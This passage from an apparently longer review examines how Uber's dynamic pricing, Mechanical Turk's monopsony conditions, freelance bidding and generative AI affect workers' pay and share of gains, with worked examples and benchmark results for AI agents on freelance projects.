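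Most of the fall in pay therefore came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. Judging by these figures, they spent about 60 percent of their available time driving to or carrying passengers before the change, and about 53 percent after it. If that share had stayed at 60 percent, pay on the tribunal's definition would have fallen only to about £21.50. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Drivers who helped plan the study had already blamed longer waits on a wave of recruitment, and that recruitment would have had the same effect under the old formula.

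Uber could keep more money without a higher mean take rate, because it took a larger percentage of expensive fares. Suppose it keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £30 fare. The average of the two rates is 25 percent, but Uber keeps £13 of the £40, or 32.5 percent. Binns and colleagues found that as fares rose, Uber's share rose and drivers earned less money per minute. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger paid.

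The amount Uber kept per hour on trips, before its other costs, rose by 38 percent. This overstates the effect of dynamic pricing, because part of the increase came from Uber raising its commission from 20 to 25 percent. The baseline period runs from January 2020 to February 2022, and the commission was still 20 percent during 2020. Figures for Uber's share between February 2022 and February 2023 are missing because Uber changed what its files recorded.

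### Whether drivers' knowledge went out of date

Drivers plan their work by guessing what a trip will pay. To test whether knowledge of past pay remained useful, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, and used them to predict pay in another year. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

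A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 when predicting pay in 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 pay, scoring minus 54, but one trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 pay. Pay after the change therefore followed a pattern that could be learned, and Binns and colleagues suggest that drivers may gradually rebuild their knowledge if Uber doesn't change the system again.

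The evidence for a break in 2023 is also mixed. The researchers write that data from before 2022 predicted later pay poorly, but one of their models, trained on 2019 trips, scored 0.83 on pay in 2024, and another, trained on 2017 trips, scored 0.79 on pay in 2023. If dynamic pricing had made old knowledge useless, those models should have failed too. Part of the collapse in scores may come from models that fail easily when a data field changes. The test is also only a stand-in for what drivers know, since no driver predicts pay from 60 variables at once.

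### Winners, losers and volunteers

Among 114 drivers with records covering both the year before and the year after dynamic pricing was introduced, average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, apparently without adjustment for inflation. Ninety-three earned less than before and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. Their pay then diverged, but the gap narrowed towards the end of 2024.

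Binns and colleagues take this as evidence of growing inequality between drivers. But they grouped drivers by whether their pay had fallen, so some divergence was inevitable, even if the differences came from luck or changes in working patterns. Comparing the full spread of drivers' pay before and after would be a better test.

The volunteers may also differ from other Uber drivers. They were 258 of about 100,000 in the country, and had signed up with an organisation that campaigns for gig workers. About 58 percent were under 40, compared with 32 percent of London's licensed private-hire drivers, though an earlier study of Uber's own records found a share of 52 percent among Uber drivers. The larger risk is that drivers whose pay had recently dropped were more likely to request their data. Unusually low pay among the volunteers would not by itself distort a comparison of the same people over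 time.

The lack of a comparison group is a greater weakness. Every British driver moved to dynamic pricing within a few months, while passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the fall in pay the new system caused. Their evidence on take rates is firmer, because Uber's share could not vary from trip to trip under the earlier fixed commission.

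### Sherman's drivers and the dispute over Uber's share

American estimates of Uber's share are much higher, but they come from very few drivers. In a 2025 analysis of more than 24,000 trips, Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, found that Uber's share had risen from 32 percent before trip-by-trip pricing to 42 percent. The National Employment Law Project's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025) also uses the 42 percent figure. GigU's *The Algorithm Scandal Behind Uber's $4+ Billion Cash Grab* adds that 22 percent of the 2024 trips paid roughly what time and distance would predict, down from 86 percent in 2019.

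GigU, which makes an app that analyses drivers' earnings, has a commercial interest in the subject. It also put Sherman in touch with three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, for a second analysis in June 2026, which covers about 50,000 of their trips over nine years. Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that Uber took no more than 20 percent of their fares about a decade ago, but more than 50 percent in some cities in 2026. A gap between fares and the drivers' pay opened in 2019, when Uber cut its payments to drivers, and widened further from 2022.

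The fifty thousand trips show three drivers' work in detail, but they do not make those drivers representative. All three used GigU, and each had driven in the same city for at least five years. A similar pattern in three drivers is still more persuasive than one driver's story. *Taking Seattle for a Ride*, published by a drivers' organisation in August 2025, offers some support from tax data on more than 1.4 million Seattle trips. It found that the amount Uber took from each fare averaged $4.69 in 2019 and rose steeply by 2024.

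Uber says it kept an average of 21 percent of fares in the third quarter of 2025, and that its American share has been around 20 percent for years. The second figure excludes the cost of the insurance Uber buys for each trip. Uber argues that this cost is not money it keeps, because states require the insurance. A driver might reasonably count as Uber's share everything the passenger paid that the driver did not receive.

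Insurance explains only part of the disagreement. Uber says insurance takes 15 percent of the average fare in Texas and 17 percent in Florida. Adding Uber's own 20 percent share gives 35 percent in Texas and 37 percent in Florida, well short of the 50 percent that Sherman found in some cities. Taxes, other fees and the kinds of trips these three drivers took could account for some of the difference. Uber's share may also be higher in those cities than its national average. Settling the matter would require a breakdown of where each fare went for a representative sample of drivers.

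Even the insurance charge is hard for outsiders to check. According to Benzinga's *Uber's Insurance Charges Varied by Ride Despite the Same Route and Driver*, Sherman later examined 120 rides over two years on the same route and found that the amount Uber assigned to insurance and operations varied between nearly identical trips. An average of what Uber keeps after insurance therefore depends on how the company allocates its costs.

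A driver's pay can rise even when the platform takes a larger share of the fare. If a fare rises from $20 to $30 while Uber's share goes from 25 to 40 percent, the driver's pay rises from $15 to $18. Gridwise, which collects data through an app for drivers, reported that American drivers' gross pay reached $24.41 per working hour in the second quarter of 2026, a seven-year high. Passengers were also choosing more premium rides, which made up 20 percent of the Uber trips Gridwise observed, up from 14 percent two years earlier. The increase in gross pay is good for drivers as a group, but it does not show whether experience still raises a driver's pay.

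### Did the return to experience fall?

None of these studies shows that the return to experience fell. Cook and colleagues measured it before Uber set drivers' pay trip by trip, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement since. Average pay can fall without changing the return to experience. Suppose beginners earned $20 an hour and veterans $22.80, a premium of 14 percent. If new rules cut their pay to $16 and $18.24, the premium would still be 14 percent. If the rules instead left beginners at $20 and cut veterans to $20.80, the premium would fall to 4 percent.

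Veterans' pay advantage over newcomers may have fallen. In Chicago, much of it came from knowing where to drive. If drivers now earn less per minute on expensive trips, as the British records indicate, finding those trips is worth less. Veterans, unlike newcomers, also had to unlearn what different trips used to pay.

Binns and colleagues found that drivers who joined after dynamic pricing began had higher hourly pay than those who had driven throughout, the opposite of the pattern in Chicago. But the newcomers may have chosen better hours, received joining bonuses or had different reasons for volunteering their data. The researchers also found no clear difference in years of experience between drivers whose pay had fallen and those whose pay had held steady or risen. This counts against the idea that the most experienced drivers lost most, although the sample was small and years are a poor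 measure of how many trips someone has made.

The drivers who did better had accepted a somewhat larger share of the trips offered to them. In Chicago, knowing which trips to refuse had been part of an experienced driver's skill, so this could mean that being selective no longer pays as well. It could equally mean that drivers who received better offers had less reason to refuse them.

The pay records of Sherman's drivers don't settle the question either. According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*, their take-home pay stayed about the same from year to year. Experience might not have raised their pay, or it might have raised it while Uber's falling rates for all drivers offset the gain. Each driver gained experience as time passed, so their records can't separate the two effects.

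A proper test would compare drivers at different stages in the same city and week, before and after the change. In its simplest form, the equation would be

log hourly pay = driver + week + β × experience + γ × (experience × after) + error.

The driver term accounts for lasting differences between people, and the week term for conditions that affect everyone. β is the return to experience under the old rules, and γ is the change in that return. If γ is negative, each additional trip raises pay by less than it used to. Experience should be measured in completed trips, as in the Chicago study. Hourly pay should count waiting time as time worked, because otherwise experienced drivers who earned the same per trip but waited longer would seem to have lost nothing.

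The test also needs drivers who were still on the old formula, because something else might have changed the value of experience at the same time. Britain had such drivers for a few months in 2023, when London had dynamic pricing and some other cities did not, but Uber has not published the exact dates for each area. Records of the trips drivers turned down would help explain any fall in the value of experience. If veterans received worse offers than beginners at the same place and time, the software would be treating the two groups differently. If the offers were the same, it would be more likely that veterans' knowledge had lost value.

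Uber has these records for all its drivers. Researchers could start with the files from the 258 British drivers, which already contain trips, payments and waiting times, but with so few drivers they could probably detect only a large change.

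## Freelance and microtask records: how workers and buyers divide the gains

Uber sets the price of a trip, but many online work sites let either the buyer or the worker set it. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for microtasks such as labelling an image, buyers called requesters post a fixed payment and workers decide whether to accept it. On freelance sites, workers usually name their own rate and buyers decide whom to hire. Economists have studied who gains on both kinds of site, and their results seem to conflict. Requesters on Mechanical Turk appear able to keep most of the value of the work, while freelancers who get hired keep nearly half.

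### A few cents more on Mechanical Turk

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated the elasticity of labour supply to a single requester at around 0.1. A requester who cut pay by 10 percent would therefore lose only about 1 percent of the workers.

Part of the evidence comes from about 645,000 batches of tasks that requesters posted between 2014 and 2017, according to the economists' 2018 working paper. They used the time until a batch disappeared from the site as a sign of how readily workers took it. A simple comparison is misleading, because tasks that pay more may also be longer or harder. The economists therefore trained software to predict both payment and duration from details such as the task's description and the time allowed. They then checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also disappeared sooner than predicted. The equation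 is

ln(duration) = −ε ln(payment) + g(task) + error,

where g(task) stands for everything the software could learn from the details. The estimate of ε was 0.08, so doubling the payment would make a batch disappear only about 6 percent sooner. One weakness is that the details included how quickly workers had been completing the batch. Higher pay may itself speed up completion, so adjusting for speed could hide part of the response to pay.

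Experiments avoid this problem. Dube and colleagues reanalysed five in which researchers had varied pay at random. In one, researchers offered 1,800 workers who had expressed interest in future tasks 3, 4 or 5 cents to classify a product review as positive or negative. Each rate went to 600 workers, who could not see what others were offered. Acceptance was 59.5 percent at 3 cents, 58.5 percent at 4 cents and 61.8 percent at 5 cents, and the difference between the lowest and highest rates could easily be due to chance. In another, researchers asked workers to think of uses for a brick. Fifty-two percent agreed to do it for nothing, 58 percent for 5 cents and 69 percent for 25 cents. Across the five experiments, the average elasticity, weighted by precision, was 0.14.

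Workers responded about as weakly to pay differences when more money was at stake, which suggests they weren't just ignoring a cent or two as too small to think about. In *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (2025), Dube, Manning and Naidu report one trial with payments around 10 cents and another, with 2,757 workers, around $1. The elasticities were generally between 0.1 and 0.2.

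Competition among Mechanical Turk's many requesters does not give workers more power, even though workers can switch between them with no obvious difficulty. Dube and colleagues suggest two reasons. Workers have different tastes in tasks, and they cannot easily tell which tasks pay best for the time they take, because the site does not let them sort by hourly pay. Requesters also have little reason to pay more for quality. In *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, Kingsley, Gray and Suri describe earlier research in which higher pay did not improve the work.

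### How much underpayment this implies

Under the monopsony wage formula, a requester facing an elasticity of 0.1 would profit most by paying 9 percent of what the work is worth to them. The 2018 working paper puts the figure below 20 percent, using a model that combines workers' willingness to start a batch with their willingness to continue. Dube, Manning and Naidu estimated elasticities of about 2 to 3 for low-wage employers in Oregon, which would put pay at 67 to 75 percent of the work's value.

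Nobody has measured what the tasks are worth to requesters, so these percentages describe what requesters could do. Suppose a requester values labels at 20 cents each and buys 1,000 of them at 10 cents each, gaining $100. With an elasticity of 0.1, halving the payment would drive away about 7 percent of the workers and raise the gain to roughly $140. The most profitable payment would be under 2 cents. A requester who keeps paying 10 cents may care about fairness, need the work quickly or not know how few workers would leave.

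So many requesters choose round numbers that they are clearly not fine-tuning their payments. The most common payment was 30 cents, followed by 5, 50 and 10 cents. Workers respond so little to pay that rounding costs requesters almost nothing, so it does not show that they are generous. A willingness to give up 0.3 percent of profit would be enough to explain the number of payments at exactly $1.

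The same weak response also implies that many workers would have accepted much less than they received. As an illustration, suppose the elasticity stays at 0.1 all the way down to a payment of zero. Workers who accept a 10-cent task would then, on average, have done it for 0.9 cents, so each gains 9.1 cents. How the surplus divides depends on the value of the task to the requester:

| Value of the task to the requester | Requester's gain | Worker's average gain | Worker's share of the surplus |
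|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | $1.00 | 9.1 cents | 8% |
| 20 cents | 10 cents | 9.1 cents | 48% |

If a task is worth $1.10 to a requester, 10 cents is the most profitable payment. If it is worth only 20 cents, the same payment gives workers almost half the surplus, even though they behave the same way. An elasticity of 0.1 is therefore strong evidence that requesters have power over pay, but weak evidence about how much they underpay. Workers could also get a large share of the surplus and still be paid badly, since 10 cents for a two-minute task is $3 an hour.

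### From freelancers' bids to their gains

Workers on a freelance site set their own rates, so the important question is how buyers respond to those rates. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) studied about 170,000 hourly jobs that buyers posted on a large site between January 2008 and June 2010. The records include every applicant, the rate each one asked for and whom the buyer hired, if anyone.

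Their model starts with the buyer's choice. The chance that a buyer hires applicant j is

p_j = exp(V_j) / (1 + Σ exp(V)), with V_j = quality_j − α log(bid_j).

The sum covers every applicant the buyer considers, and the 1 stands for hiring nobody. Quality is the value the buyer sees in the applicant's profile, which includes skills, past jobs and feedback. The larger α is, the more a high bid lowers an applicant's chance of being hired.

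Better freelancers tend to ask for more, so a simple comparison of bids and hires would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. To avoid this problem, Stanton and Thomas used two sources of differences in bids that were unrelated to quality. When the rupee rises against the dollar, dollars buy less in India, so Indian freelancers bid higher in dollars. Freelancers also bid less in weeks when similar jobs attract many applicants, because they are less likely to find other work on the site.

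On average, an applicant who raises their bid by 1 percent reduces their chance of getting the job by 4.84 percent. The next step assumes that freelancers choose the bid that gives them the best expected result. A higher bid pays more if they win but makes winning less likely, and the best balance is

take-home rate = cost × e/(e − 1),

where e is that elasticity of 4.84 and cost is the lowest rate at which the job is worth doing. For a freelancer with a cost of $7, the formula gives a take-home rate of about $8.80, a markup of 26 percent. With the full range of buyers in the model, hired workers have an average cost of $7.08 and a markup of 28 percent, so they gain $1.97 an hour.

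The buyer's gain is how much higher the bid could have been before the buyer would have done better to hire nobody, and it averages $2.27 an hour. Together with the workers' gain, this makes a surplus of $4.24 an hour, of which workers get 46 percent. The margins of error are wide, from about $1.10 to $2.80 for workers and $0.80 to $3.70 for buyers, so the true split could be quite different. The calculation leaves out the site's 10 percent fee, which is $1.14 an hour at the average bid. Counting the whole fee as surplus would reduce the workers' share to 37 percent, though some of it covers the site's costs.

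### Why competition does not remove the markup

In an average month, about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 jobs and only 1,100 got one. Stanton and Thomas give two reasons why freelancers still bid above their costs despite having so many rivals. First, buyers see real differences between applicants, and a fairly typical difference in profiles matters as much to them as a 38 percent difference in pay. Second, buyers consider only about 18 applicants per job on average. If they considered everyone, the average markup in the model would be 20 percent instead of 28.

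At the time, the site by default listed applicants in the order they had applied. The first few had more than a 20 percent chance of some response from the buyer, such as a message, but the 45th had less than 5 percent. An application among the first ten was worth an expected $2.18 to the worker, compared with 55 cents for one in positions 31 to 40. Applying early did far more to get a buyer's attention than bidding low.

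The site did not yet use algorithmic recommendations, so these results show how freelancers fared with very little automated sorting. A program that lists the best-reviewed applicants first would give them the advantage that early applicants had. Stanton and Thomas think later recommendation tools probably reduce the number of workers each buyer considers, which would increase the market power of the workers still considered. Software could raise pay for highly ranked freelancers while making it harder for others to find work. Better search could instead let buyers compare more applicants, which would push bids down.

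### Checking the markup with a survey

The 28 percent markup estimate depends on freelancers bidding as the model assumes. As the model predicts, the same person bids less when more people have already applied. Bids are about 3.5 percent lower when the person applies in positions 61 to 70 than when they are among the first ten, compared with a predicted fall of about 2.4 percent.

In autumn 2023, Stanton and Thomas also posted a paid survey as a job on a leading site, and 113 freelancers from 39 countries completed it. The survey asked for the lowest rate they would have accepted for their last hourly job. The researchers then adjusted the answers to resemble those of a random sample of freelancers who had been hired before.

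| Actual pay compared with | Average markup, raw answers | Average markup, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable rate before starting the job | 24% | 38% |
| Lowest acceptable rate after finishing it | 16% | 15% |
| What the worker could earn off the site | 50% | 23% |

The survey supports the claim that freelancers usually earn more than their minimum rate, but how much more is less clear. Stanton and Thomas describe the results as broadly consistent with their model, citing markups of 23 to 38 percent over that minimum. Their range leaves out the 15 percent markup that workers reported after finishing the job, which may be the best measure of their gain because they knew by then how hard the work was. Only 84 people answered the questions about their minimum rate. On fixed-price jobs, the adjusted markup after completion was 62 percent, though the answers varied enormously.

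### The applicants nobody hires

Everyone in the survey had worked on the site before. In the earlier records, only 8 percent of applicants got even one job in 30 months, although the average applicant tried for 23. Stanton and Thomas cite similar figures for large sites since then, with 10 percent of workers earning anything in 2013 and 9.6 percent in 2020.

Workers who got jobs gained an average of $320 each over the period, or $4.52 million in total, before the cost of applying. Stanton and Thomas assume that each application takes five minutes, which puts the total cost of applying at $2.62 million and workers' combined net gain at $1.9 million. Applicants who got no jobs lost about $7 worth of time each.

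This net gain depends heavily on the assumption that an application takes five minutes. If it took ten, applying would cost $5.24 million and workers as a group would lose. They would break even at a little under nine minutes. Stanton and Thomas argue that five minutes is probably too high, since many people still apply to jobs that already have 40 applicants, when their expected gain is very small. But some of these applicants may be too optimistic about their chances, because people who have never had a job on the site have little evidence to judge by.

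### A simulated payroll tax

Stanton and Thomas also used their model to ask what would happen if governments treated freelancers more like employees. They simulated a 10 percent tax on buyers, similar to the payroll tax that American employers pay. Freelancers' bids, including the tax, rose by almost 9 percent, and buyers became about a quarter less likely to hire for a given job. Fewer new buyers therefore gained hiring experience, and experienced buyers posted 67 percent fewer jobs.

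The effect on workers depended on what happened to the tax revenue and on whether high bids discouraged buyers from posting again:

| Change in workers' total gains | High bids discourage later posts | High bids do not |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps the revenue | −59% | −28% |
| Government returns the revenue to workers | −37% | +12% |

Stanton and Thomas consider the left-hand column more realistic because, in their data, buyers who had faced higher bids posted less often. But the changes in average bids they studied were fairly small, typically around 4 percent, and the simulated tax raises bids by more than twice as much. Buyers might react differently to a large, permanent increase.

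The simulation also keeps the mix of workers, the number of applicants each buyer considers and the site's policies unchanged, although a site facing this tax might cut its fee or improve its matching. A tax doesn't capture everything that comes with being an employee, since workers may value sick pay or protection against dismissal at more or less than it costs to provide. About 89 percent of transactions crossed a national border, so it is unclear how many of these freelancers one country's employment law would cover.

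A second simulation, in the supplemental appendix, imposed a wage floor of $7 an hour. With the set of jobs posted held fixed, workers' gains fell by only 2.6 percent, because higher pay for those hired nearly made up for fewer hires. The larger losses again came from buyers posting fewer jobs. In *Who really benefits from the online gig economy?* (2025), Thomas argues that traditional regulation would not help the workers who most need protection, those who find no work. The simulations support that conclusion if buyers are as sensitive to price as the model assumes.

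### Reconciling the two results

The elasticities of 0.1 and 4.84 don't contradict each other, because they measure the behaviour of opposite sides of the market.

| | Mechanical Turk | Freelance site |
|---|---|---|
| Who names the price | The requester | The worker |
| Typical job | A short task for cents or a few dollars | About 71 hours of work in total |
| Response measured | Workers' response to pay | Buyers' response to bids |
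| Effect of a 1% change against them | About 0.1% of workers leave | The chance of a hire falls by about 4.8% |
| Who can get work | Anyone who meets the requester's conditions | About 8% of applicants in 30 months |

In both markets, the side that sets the price can profit when the other side has trouble comparing alternatives. Requesters on Mechanical Turk can pay less partly because workers cannot easily find the best-paid task, and freelancers can charge more partly because buyers on the freelance site do not read every application. Pay is also harder to push down when workers differ in ways buyers care about. A buyer may pay extra for a particular web developer, while a requester who needs a thousand labels has little reason to care who produces them.

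Both results also assume that the side that sets the price makes full use of its power. The survey offers some support for this assumption about freelancers. The evidence is thinner for requesters, because their payments alone do not show how much more they would have paid. The real gap between the two markets could therefore be smaller than the headline figures.

Freelancers' 46 percent share applies only to those who get hired, so it leaves out unsuccessful applicants. Workers on Mechanical Turk may earn little per task, but they do not have to compete with other applicants to start one. Someone choosing between the sites would need to consider the chance of being hired as well as the pay.

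### What completed jobs are worth

Stanton and Thomas estimate that the lowest rate a freelancer will accept rises by about 20 percent between the first hire and the fifth. Markups over that rate vary little between workers, so bids must rise by a similar proportion. A freelancer who would have accepted $8 an hour at first would accept no less than about $9.60 by the fifth hire.

They suggest this is because many freelancers' best alternative is another job on the same site. A work record makes that job easier to get, so it raises the worker's outside option even if nobody off the site sees it. Ahmed and colleagues' hiring experiment points to a benefit of roughly the same size, since newcomers had to charge 20 percent less to get as many callbacks as people with a record.

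Pay rose in only 6.6 percent of working relationships between a buyer and a freelancer, and the typical raise was 13.6 percent, according to the supplemental appendix. Freelancers therefore seem to increase their pay mainly by asking new clients for more. This resembles an ordinary career in which people move to better employers, but without the promotions and seniority pay that come from staying.

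Most freelancers in the records never reached a fifth hire. Those who got any work averaged little more than two hires in the 30 months. A 20 percent increase in pay also means less to someone who works a few weeks a year than to someone with steady work.

During the years that Dube and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk, requesters could restrict a task to workers with a high approval rate (the share of their past tasks that requesters had accepted), but had little ability to pay some workers more than others for the same task. A good record could therefore give a worker access to more tasks without raising the pay for any of them. Workers could still earn more per hour by learning which tasks were quick and which requesters were reliable, but this knowledge is useful only on the site.

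### When nearly everyone has a good rating

Ratings are less useful when most rated workers have high ones. In Stanton and Thomas's records, 43 percent of the applicants for an average job had no feedback and 37 percent had a score of at least 4.5 out of 5, so about two-thirds of those with feedback scored that high.

Buyers have little reason to rate freelancers strictly. A low score could keep a freelancer from getting future work, and freelancers on this site rated buyers too, so a harsh buyer risked a bad review in return. Even Stanton and Thomas gave respondents five out of five for completing their eight-minute survey and passing two simple attention checks. A later buyer could not learn from that score how well a respondent could design a website.

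In the hiring formula, the odds of a buyer choosing one applicant over another depend on the difference in V between them. As scores drift upward, which economists call reputation inflation, more applicants have five stars. If two applicants both have five stars, the stars add the same amount to each V and cancel out. A newcomer without a score is still at a disadvantage, so a first good review may remain valuable long after further good reviews have stopped helping. A single poor review also becomes more damaging because it stands out.

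A site can get around rating inflation by ranking workers against one another. Upwork reserves its highest badge for the top 1 percent, so the number of workers with that badge cannot grow faster than the site's workforce, however generous clients become. But as with priority on DoorDash, one worker's gain comes at another's expense.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta found that skills certificates raise earnings by reassuring buyers, but certificates have a similar weakness. If every applicant had the same one, it would no longer help a buyer choose between them, although it might persuade more buyers to hire someone.

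### Skill, visibility or the exit of weaker workers

The best evidence is for visibility. In both Pallais's trial and the certificate study, buyers paid for information about skill that workers already had.

Freelancers presumably also get better at their work, but these records don't measure by how much. They include buyers' ratings, which are less informative because they are inflated, but no repeated tests of workers' skills. Some of what freelancers learn may be about the site. A programmer who starts applying within an hour of a job being posted, or who gets better at estimating how long a job will take, can earn more without writing better code.

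When weaker workers leave, the return to experience can look larger than it is. Suppose ten newcomers can charge $8 an hour and ten others $12. If the $8 group quits after one job, average pay rises from $10 on the first job to $12 by the fifth, a 20 percent increase, even though nobody got a raise. Exit on this scale is plausible because so few applicants ever get work.

A researcher could separate skill from visibility by giving freelancers the same short test after their first and fifth jobs, and hiding the record of those jobs from a random half of buyers. If buyers who could not see the record still paid more for experienced workers, the premium would reflect better work. Otherwise, the premium would depend on the record, and freelancers would lose it when they moved to a site or employer that ignored their record.

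## Freelancers since generative AI, and the paid work of training it

The freelancers in Stanton and Thomas's records competed for jobs only with one another. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, clients who need an article or a few lines of code have been able to ask software for it instead of hiring someone. Demand for freelancers has fallen in the fields where the software does best, and some people who lost work there now earn money writing and grading the material that companies use to train the software.

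### Freelance work before and after ChatGPT

Most studies of generative AI's effect on freelancers compare work that the software handles well with work where it is less useful, before and after its release. If the two kinds of work would otherwise have moved in parallel, a gap that opens afterwards measures the software's effect. Freelance sites suit this method because clients hire for short jobs and can stop hiring quickly. Conventional employment statistics may miss early use of AI, as an article from the research institute Brookings points out.

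Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. In simplified form, their equation is

outcome = β × (exposed occupation × after release) + past record + freelancer + month + error,

where β is the extra change in exposed occupations once the software was available. Writers, editors and proofreaders got 2 percent fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT's release and earned 5.2 percent less, relative to freelancers in less exposed occupations. Designers, image editors and artists had lost almost exactly as much after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out earlier in 2022. Finding the same pattern among different workers at a different date makes coincidence less likely.

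The 2 percent figure probably understates the loss. Most freelancers start no job in a typical month, so Hui and colleagues used a transformation that resembles a logarithm but accepts zeros. When zeros are this common, its results can't be read reliably as percentages. They also report that the chance of starting any job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level, and that freelancers who still found work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together these figures imply a fall of about 14 percent in the number of jobs, since 0.9 × 0.953 is 0.86. The data also leave out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023.

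Job posts fell further. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had dropped 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work. The technology site The Decoder reports that their data cover 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, and that writing posts alone fell by about 30 percent. The remaining posts were for more complex jobs and offered higher pay, but that does not mean anyone got a raise. If a site has eight $50 jobs and two $200 jobs, the average is $80. If four of the $50 jobs disappear, the average rises to $100, but the total available to freelancers falls from $800 to $600.

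Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, sorted job posts on a large freelancing site into 116 skill groups and used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT could substitute for each skill, complement it or do neither. Posts for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell 20 to 50 percent below where they would otherwise have been, with the sharpest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Posts for machine-learning programming rose 24 percent, and those for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a similar split across studies, with losses in language work and gains in some technical work.

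Gains of this kind may not last. *AI and Jobs* (2023) proposes that improvements in AI help freelancers in a field until it reaches an "inflection point", after which further improvements harm them. The study found that freelancers completed fewer jobs in markets where AI mainly displaced them, and more where it mainly made them more productive. On this theory, a web developer who benefited from the models of 2023 could lose work to those of 2026 without becoming worse at the job.

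### Whether a good record protected anyone

Hui and colleagues checked whether freelancers with better records lost less. They tried six measures: the number of past jobs, past earnings, the skill level clients had asked for, the success score, the hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. Freelancers with stronger records did not lose less on any of these measures, and on several they lost more.

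The evidence that the best freelancers were hit hardest is weaker than the evidence that they had no protection. Many of the differences, particularly in income, could be due to chance, and freelancers who rarely worked had few jobs to lose. The economists also saw badges, success scores and hourly rates only in April 2023, after the software had arrived. Some freelancers who lost work may have lost their badge too. That would make the remaining badge holders look safer than they were, so it cannot explain why the badge appeared to offer no protection.

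The hiring formula from Stanton and Thomas suggests a reason. A client can choose one of the applicants or hire nobody, and software makes hiring nobody more attractive. Suppose a top-rated freelancer has a weight of 3 in the client's choice, a less proven one has a weight of 1, and software raises the weight of hiring nobody from 1 to 4.

| Client's choice | Chance before the software | Chance after |
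|---|---|---|
| Top-rated freelancer | 60% | 37.5% |
| Less proven freelancer | 20% | 12.5% |
| Nobody | 20% | 50% |

Both freelancers lose three-eighths of their chance of being hired, which is 22.5 percentage points for the top-rated one and 7.5 for the other. The client is still three times as likely to pick the top-rated freelancer as the other, so the rating gives as much of an advantage as before among clients who hire someone. The calculation assumes that software is equally attractive to every client. Top freelancers would lose less if the clients who wanted the best writers also trusted software least.

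Software and better novices also affect the replaceability bargain differently. In the earlier example, novices would not work for less than $15 an hour, which limited how cheaply a client could replace an experienced worker. Software has no such minimum. If a client gets $20 worth of output from software for $2, the client gains $18. An experienced freelancer who produces $30 worth would have to accept $12 to match that gain. The freelancer would do better to take $15 elsewhere, and so loses the job instead of taking a pay cut. This fits the finding by Hui and colleagues that top freelancers did not significantly lower their prices, although the researchers could only estimate prices by dividing monthly income by the number of jobs.

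Experience did help in some fields. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for novices generally declined even where AI complemented human skills. Beginners in those fields may have more trouble getting the first rating that Pallais's trial showed to be valuable. For established freelancers, the choice of field seems to have mattered more than their standing within it. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, distinguishes standardised services from complex expertise, which freelancers can use AI to enhance. Routine copywriting is a standardised service, so even freelancers with five-star records in it are more exposed to AI.

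### When faster work lowers the price

The data in Hui and colleagues' study end five months after ChatGPT's release, and much of the newer evidence on freelancers comes from interviews. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a researcher interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of the users expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. Their accounts suggest it could also hurt the people who keep their jobs, because clients who use the same tools know how little time the work now takes and base the price on that.

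For example, a writer who spends five hours on a $100 article earns $20 an hour. If AI cuts the time to two hours and the price stays the same, the writer earns $50 an hour. If the client instead keeps paying $20 an hour, the article brings in $40, and the writer needs two and a half times as many articles to fill the same week. Thirty interviews show why a study of productivity alone could report a large gain while freelancers' incomes fell, but they cannot show how often clients reprice work this way.

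*From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers who rely on AI risk "compounding" deskilling, in which falling demand pushes them to learn only what they can sell right away, and this shallow learning then makes their skills worth less. This is plausible, but testing it would require following the same freelancers for years. Imteyaz and Rajpal (2026), in *Upskilling with Generative AI*, found that freelancers use generative AI to organise their studies but not as their main learning resource.

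### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures replaceability more directly, by giving real paid freelance projects to AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a task over many steps without help. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its result was at least as good as a human professional's.

In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 41.3 percent in November 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic reports scores of about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

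An agent can affect pay long before it succeeds on most projects, because a client can try it first and hire a person only if it fails. If running the agent costs $10 and checking the result takes $30 of the client's time, each attempt costs $40. The attempt is worthwhile when

success rate × freelancer's fee > $40.

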